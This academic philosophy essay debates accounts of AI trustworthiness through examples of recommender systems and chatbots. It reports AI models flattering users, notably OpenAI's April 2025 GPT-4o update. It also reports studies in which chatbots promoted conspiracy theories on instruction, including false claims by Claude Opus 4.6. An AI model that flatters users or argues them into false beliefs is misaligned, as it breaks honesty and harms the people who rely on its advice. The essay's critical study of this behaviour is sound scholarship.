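Kelp and Simion's stronger objection is that a network can treat people unjustly even if all its parts are sound. Systemic racism or sexism can persist when everyone involved has perfect goodwill and every machine is reliable. As they read Song, she implies that we can and should trust such a network, and they think this is wrong.

This could happen on a simple video platform that can't tell which languages its viewers speak. Suppose it shows each new video to 1,000 people chosen at random and keeps recommending it only if they watch for an average of at least 0.4 minutes. Thirty of the 1,000 speak a minority dialect. When someone uploads a video in that dialect, those 30 people watch for ten minutes each and nobody else watches. That makes 300 minutes in total, or an average of 0.3, so the platform stops recommending the video. It keeps recommending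 an ordinary video in the main language, which averages 0.5 minutes.

Dialect speakers therefore hardly ever find videos in their own language, even though they would watch them for twenty times as long as the average viewer watches an ordinary video. The measurements are accurate, and the same rule applies to every video. The engineers may sincerely want everyone to find something to watch. On Song's account, as Kelp and Simion describe it, the network is trustworthy.

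The objection is fair, but awkward for Kelp and Simion to make. On their own account, the recommender on this platform is trustworthy at keeping people watching, and its injustice doesn't count against it. They would answer that a system can be trustworthy even if people shouldn't trust it. Song could say the same about an unjust network if she gave up the claim that we should trust every network that meets her conditions. The objection damages her view more than theirs only because she says more about what people should do.

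She could also strengthen her conditions. Her 2024 version requires well-established social systems, which might include a way for dialect speakers to complain and get the rule changed. But an unjust system can also be well established, so she would need to require that the institutions be just, or at least able to notice and correct injustices that no individual intended.

The newer version of Song's account may handle this better. She wrote *Beyond the algorithm* with Julian Savulescu and Michael Dunn in March 2026. According to a bioethics newsletter from the National University of Singapore (NUS, 2026), they argue that nobody can assess an AI's trustworthiness from the algorithm alone, and they propose a framework for weighing conflicting attributes across the technological, human and institutional parts of a network.

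They call their method "lexical threshold-based" in the title. A lexical rule generally gives one consideration absolute priority over another, as the first letter of a word takes priority in a dictionary. With a threshold, the consideration comes first only until it reaches some minimum, after which people can weigh it against others. Such a rule could require a minimum of fairness before a platform gets any credit for being accurate or entertaining. The platform with the 0.4-minute rule would fail, however much most viewers enjoyed it.

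If people inspected the recommender, the staff and the institutions separately for fairness, each might pass, because each treats everyone alike. They would have to measure what happens to dialect speakers when all the parts work together. A speaker at Oxford in February 2026 proposed a test that does this. She argued that people should consider an AI trustworthy only if it demonstrably "encapsulates the interests of those affected by it", particularly vulnerable groups (OxTalks, 2026). The dialect speakers' interests have little influence on which videos the platform keeps.

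Any such test involves moral judgments about whose interests count and how much. Song can accept this more easily than Simion and Kelp can, since she already requires goodwill. On her account, the moral standard then applies to the whole network, and the technology still needs only to be reliable.

### Judging an institution

Purves, Sturm and Madock, in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, also look beyond the machine to its surroundings, but they don't require goodwill. They think earlier accounts either reserve trustworthiness for full agents, which makes the idea of trustworthy AI nonsense, or reduce it to reliability, which makes even mere tools count as trustworthy. They propose to model trustworthy AI on trustworthy institutions, and to understand AI as a complex system within an institution. To be trustworthy, the AI has to be competent at its task, respond to the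 morally salient facts of the situation in which people use it, and provide public evidence of both.

Responsiveness explains much of what Song uses goodwill to explain, and in some cases explains it better. The well-meaning platform and the one with the 0.4-minute rule would both fail if nothing in the institution responded to the harm, whatever the staff felt about their viewers. A hospital that uses a cancer detector can be responsive through its doctors and complaints office, even if the detector responds only to images.

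YouTube fares worse on the requirement of public evidence. The company's published figures on borderline content were incomplete, and researchers can no longer audit the site as they once did. YouTube may have become much better at protecting viewers from conspiracy theories, but outsiders can't easily tell. On the institutional model, this lack of clear evidence counts against its trustworthiness even if its recommendations are excellent. An institution that asks millions of strangers for their trust arguably owes them some way to check, even though a person can be trustworthy without being able to prove it.

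However, Purves and colleagues apply their model only to AI that informs decisions about whether someone qualifies for a benefit or a harm. They argue that no other AI can suitably be called trustworthy or untrustworthy. A credit scorer fits this description, but YouTube's recommender doesn't seem to when it suggests videos to viewers. For them, it would be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, which is what Ryan concludes about all AI.

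People who make videos might be a different case. When YouTube demotes a channel, it treats the channel as not qualifying for recommendation, and the owner may lose her income. If an automated system informs that decision, the model could cover the system. The owner of a beekeeping channel could then call it untrustworthy for mistaking her for a conspiracy theorist, but a viewer who had watched conspiracy videos for a year could not make a similar complaint. There seems to be little reason for the restriction to favour her, since both depend on the platform and can suffer from how it works.

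### A recommender with nobody behind it

Norms about use, networks and institutions all depend on having people to hold to account. Suppose a company releases its recommender as free software and then closes. Nobody maintains it, but people keep copies on their own computers. Each copy learns from what its owner watches, and some copies lead their owners towards conspiracy theories. The company no longer exists to betray them, and it has no executives whose goodwill they could doubt.

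One owner could still sensibly warn another not to rely on the software's recommendations. Song could say that the network has lost the trustworthy people it needs, but this would also be true of an abandoned program that recommended only excellent documentaries. Kelp and Simion could say that the warning is about how to use the software, but the reason for the warning is what the software does to people who rely on it. It seems reasonable to hold the software to a moral standard, even though only a person could have a duty to fix it.

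## Chatbots trained to please and chatbots designed to be good

Simion and Kelp can also answer their critics by letting designers write moral norms into a machine's function. If a company intends its chatbot to be honest, honesty is one of the chatbot's design functions, and on the functional account the chatbot ought to be honest. The obligation comes from the designers' intentions, so nobody has to explain how moral norms could bind a machine directly. Chatbots are a good test of this idea because some makers publish statements of how their chatbots should behave.

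In 2023 a chatbot seemed a poor candidate for trust. Carter described OpenAI's ChatGPT as "optimised for conversational fluency". People often used it to look up facts, but he argued that representing the world accurately was not its function, because its training favoured fluency over accuracy when the two conflicted.

This description is too simple for later versions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that developers first train a base model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave. OpenAI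 therefore trains its models to be accurate, but also to please people.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.4 for users' approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality makes up 80% of the total and approval 20%, the honest answer wins by 0.80 to 0.66. If quality's share falls to 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.60.

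OpenAI's standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for flattery and released the update anyway. By Sunday 27 April it could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

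The functional account fits this episode well. OpenAI says the Model Spec "explicitly discourages" flattery, so the update failed to do something its designers intended, however much people enjoyed it. The reward signals were only a means to what OpenAI wanted, and the company withdrew the update when it saw the result. This answers the objection that the design was whatever the signals rewarded, and that the flattering model therefore worked properly.

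### Trust in a flattering chatbot

People may well trust a chatbot more when it flatters them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first measured how often 11 models took the user's side, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

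The researchers then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read an AI response that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the second, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or the opposite.

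After the live conversations, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were. They were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Their trust in the chatbot's competence was 8% higher than the other group's, and their trust in its moral character, including its truthfulness and integrity, was 9% higher. Both differences were 6% in the experiment with imagined quarrels. In both experiments, people were 13% more inclined to use the flattering system again.

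These differences are modest, and the comparison probably exaggerates them. The other chatbot in the live experiment was instructed to treat people's behaviour as unjustified, so some of the gap in trust may reflect annoyance at its criticism. Still, participants called the two chatbots fair and objective about equally often, so many of them evidently didn't notice the flattery.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, adds an experiment with 801 people. Some believed a person had written the response, while others knew it came from an AI. Flattery influenced both groups' views of the quarrel about equally, so labelling advice as AI-generated is unlikely to protect anyone from this effect.

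Nyrup asked whether a system should count as trustworthy if it stayed in use by convincing users that it was unbiased. A flattering chatbot is close to a real example. It also creates a problem for Simion and Kelp's rule that etiological norms override design norms. If chatbots stay in use partly because people like being agreed with, agreeing with users may become an etiological function. The rule, which counted against the cancer detector's bad design, would then let that function override the designers' good intentions.

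Simion and Kelp could call flattery a by-product, like the thumping of a heart. The April update gives them some support, since extreme flattery got that version withdrawn within days. But milder flattery has lasted longer. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, months before the update, and it sided with people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. If flattery brings users back, it isn't a mere by-product, but the experiments don't settle whether it does, because they measured only what people said they would do after one encounter.

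### Chatbots that argue about conspiracy theories

A chatbot can also change people's minds by disagreeing with them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the effect lasted for two months. The original paper reported 2,190 participants. The journal *Science* later issued an expression of concern (Retraction Watch, *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). According to Phelan's summary for the journal's publisher, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the published data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026. With these data, the main analyses cover 2,044 people and the reduction is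 still about 20%.

Familiar conspiracy theories are easier to answer because much evidence against them already exists. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot against newer ones. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, their two experiments involved 1,514 Americans who held conspiratorial beliefs about the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 or the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025, and the chatbot could counter such theories while they were still emerging.

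Chatbots can also promote conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied 3,996 Americans, who each discussed a theory they were unsure about. Belief fell by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale when GPT-4o argued against the theory, and rose by 11.9 points when it argued in favour. Later corrections more than reversed the increase. In the first of the four experiments, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people whose chatbot had promoted the theory, and by 0.37 points among those whose chatbot had argued against it. This is weak evidence that people trust a misleading chatbot more, because the article's pooled analysis shows a small difference in the opposite direction.

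When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, it still reduced belief by 11 points when arguing against a theory, but raised belief by only 4.6 points when arguing for one. This is encouraging, but a chatbot can still mislead people with true statements by leaving out the facts that would put them in context. If its designers intended only that each statement be true, that would be its only obligation, and it could meet it perfectly while leaving users with false beliefs. To rule this out, the designers would have to intend that it not mislead people at all.

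The results also raise the question of whose intentions determine a chatbot's function. In the last experiment, the researchers asked four newer models to promote conspiracy theories. GPT-5.2 tried in only 21% of conversations and usually argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied, and belief rose by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 was the least trustworthy of the four if the people who write the instructions count as designers, but probably the most trustworthy if only the company that trained the model counts and that company wanted an honest chatbot.

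Simion and Kelp don't discuss machines with several designers. They could say that someone who gives a chatbot instructions is using it rather than designing it, just as stabbing someone with a kitchen knife doesn't give the knife a new function. This seems right for a single conversation. But many companies build products on another firm's model and write standing instructions that determine what the product is for. It is hard to deny that these companies design something.

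### Honesty as a design function

OpenAI and Anthropic have made some of these aims explicit in published statements of how their chatbots should behave. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic published a constitution for its chatbot, Claude, in January 2026. Under the constitution, Claude should not tell even white lies, flatter people, or seek their engagement for its own sake. If these documents express what the designers intend, the functional account implies that ChatGPT and Claude are obliged to be honest.

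This narrows the dispute considerably. Even Kelp and Simion can accept that a chatbot ought not to deceive people, because this obligation, though moral in content, comes from the chatbot's function. So Carter and Nyrup could call a deceptive chatbot untrustworthy, and Kelp and Simion could agree.

The constitution also expresses the much broader hope that Claude will be good and wise. If being good were a design function, Claude's functional obligations would include whatever goodness requires of something in its position, even things Anthropic had never considered. Moral norms would then affect Claude's trustworthiness almost as much as if they applied to it directly.

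A document is only evidence of what a company intends, because companies can publish aims that they don't pursue. OpenAI uses the Model Spec in training and its testers check new models against it, which suggests that the aims are genuine. But in April 2025 OpenAI released a model without testing for a fault that the document discourages. A chatbot can also fall well short of what its company sincerely intends. In the experiment with newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to promote the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to, and about 41% of the claims it made in those attempts were false. On the functional account, a chatbot that should be honest but does this is to that extent untrustworthy, which seems right.

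### Nyrup's two recommenders

Nyrup thinks that treating moral aims as design functions leads to the wrong rankings. He imagines two recommenders. The designers of the first wanted it to avoid polarising people, but it reduces polarisation only slightly. The designers of the second cared only about engagement, and it does everything they wanted. Because only the second fulfils all its functions, it seems more trustworthy. Nyrup thinks the first should rank higher, because any success in reducing polarisation ought to count in a system's favour.

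Simion and Kelp might avoid this ranking by counting the obligations that each system meets. They say that a normal cancer detector is more trustworthy than the flawed one "via meeting more of its obligations". The first recommender could likewise get credit for its small success against polarisation as well as for holding attention.

Suppose both recommenders always hold attention when they should, and the first avoids polarising people in one in ten of the cases where it should.

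| Invented figures | Recommender meant to avoid polarisation | Recommender meant only to engage |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation to hold attention | Met 100% of the time | Met 100% of the time |
| Obligation to avoid polarisation | Met 10% of the time | No such obligation |
| Average across its obligations | 55% | 100% |
| Total, counting each fully met obligation as 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The total gives the ranking Nyrup wants, but only by a small margin. If avoiding polarisation meant that the first recommender held attention only 85% of the time, its total would fall to 0.95 and it would rank second again.

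Adding up obligations gives worse results in other cases. A company could raise its engagement-only recommender's total trustworthiness to 3.0 by having it also display the time and the weather. Adding a harmful function, such as collecting viewers' private data, would also raise the total if the system performed it well.

The total also doesn't fit Simion and Kelp's definition of trustworthiness as closeness to a maximum. The engagement-only recommender already does everything it ought to do, so it is at the maximum and no system can rank above it. Counting worked for the detectors because they are of the same type, so both ought to recognise ordinary tumours. When two systems have the same obligations, the one that meets more of them is also closer to the maximum. The recommenders have different obligations, so the one that meets more may not be closer to the maximum.

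Simion and Kelp might do better to compare the recommenders only on avoiding polarisation. If having no duty to avoid it counts as failing in that duty, the first recommender scores 10% and the second 0%, as Nyrup would want. But a kettle would also score 0%. So would an engagement-only recommender that happened to reduce polarisation greatly, although Nyrup thinks any success should count.

Nyrup's preferred ranking may be less obvious than he supposes. A man who promises a charity £100 a month and sends £10 does more good than a neighbour who promises and gives nothing. But the charity's treasurer has more reason to call the man untrustworthy, because she may have planned her budget around his promise. A viewer could similarly come to depend on a recommender that its makers advertised as good for public debate. The first recommender might be better without being more trustworthy.

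But Simion and Kelp can't easily give this answer, because in arguing against Hawley they ranked a self-driving car that sometimes fails above one that refuses every trip. If taking on a task and partly succeeding is better than never taking it on, that should also hold for avoiding polarisation. They could reply that a car that never goes anywhere isn't doing what cars are for, whereas the engagement-only recommender does its whole job. But Nyrup disputes that its job should be limited to holding attention.

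### Designers with lower aims

The ranking depends on how ambitious the designers were. If the designers of the first recommender had wanted only to reduce polarisation slightly, it would have fulfilled that function completely, and the two recommenders would tie. A company whose system fell short of its goal could therefore build an identical copy with a more modest goal, and the copy would rank as more trustworthy.

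The same applies to the GPT-4o update. Suppose another company trains an identical model, with the same flattering answers, and sells it as a companion that always takes your side. Its designers never wanted it to be candid. A woman who asks either model about a quarrel with her sister is assured that she did nothing wrong, and becomes less willing to apologise. Judged only by the norms each was designed to meet, OpenAI's model failed her while the companion worked perfectly.

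The companion's obligation to be accurate might come from the history of chatbots. Carter noted that people use ChatGPT to look things up, and they would probably use chatbots much less if the answers were usually wrong. Giving accurate answers may therefore be an etiological function of chatbots. If so, the companion would be obliged to answer accurately even if its designers made it to invent facts. This is the best reply Simion and Kelp can give, and it works well for questions about history or medicine.

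It works less well for the quarrel. The companion may get every fact right and still give the woman bad advice by never mentioning her sister's side. Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering chatbot was less likely to bring up the other person's perspective, and that people rated its responses as better. Candid advice may therefore not be what has kept chatbots in use. The company could also say that its product is a companion, a different type of product that people keep because it is pleasant to talk to.

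Simion and Kelp could say that the company should have designed a more candid companion. That would appeal to a moral norm that applies to the company, and they would still have to call the companion trustworthy. Yet the woman has the same reason not to trust either model's advice about her sister, whatever the designers intended.
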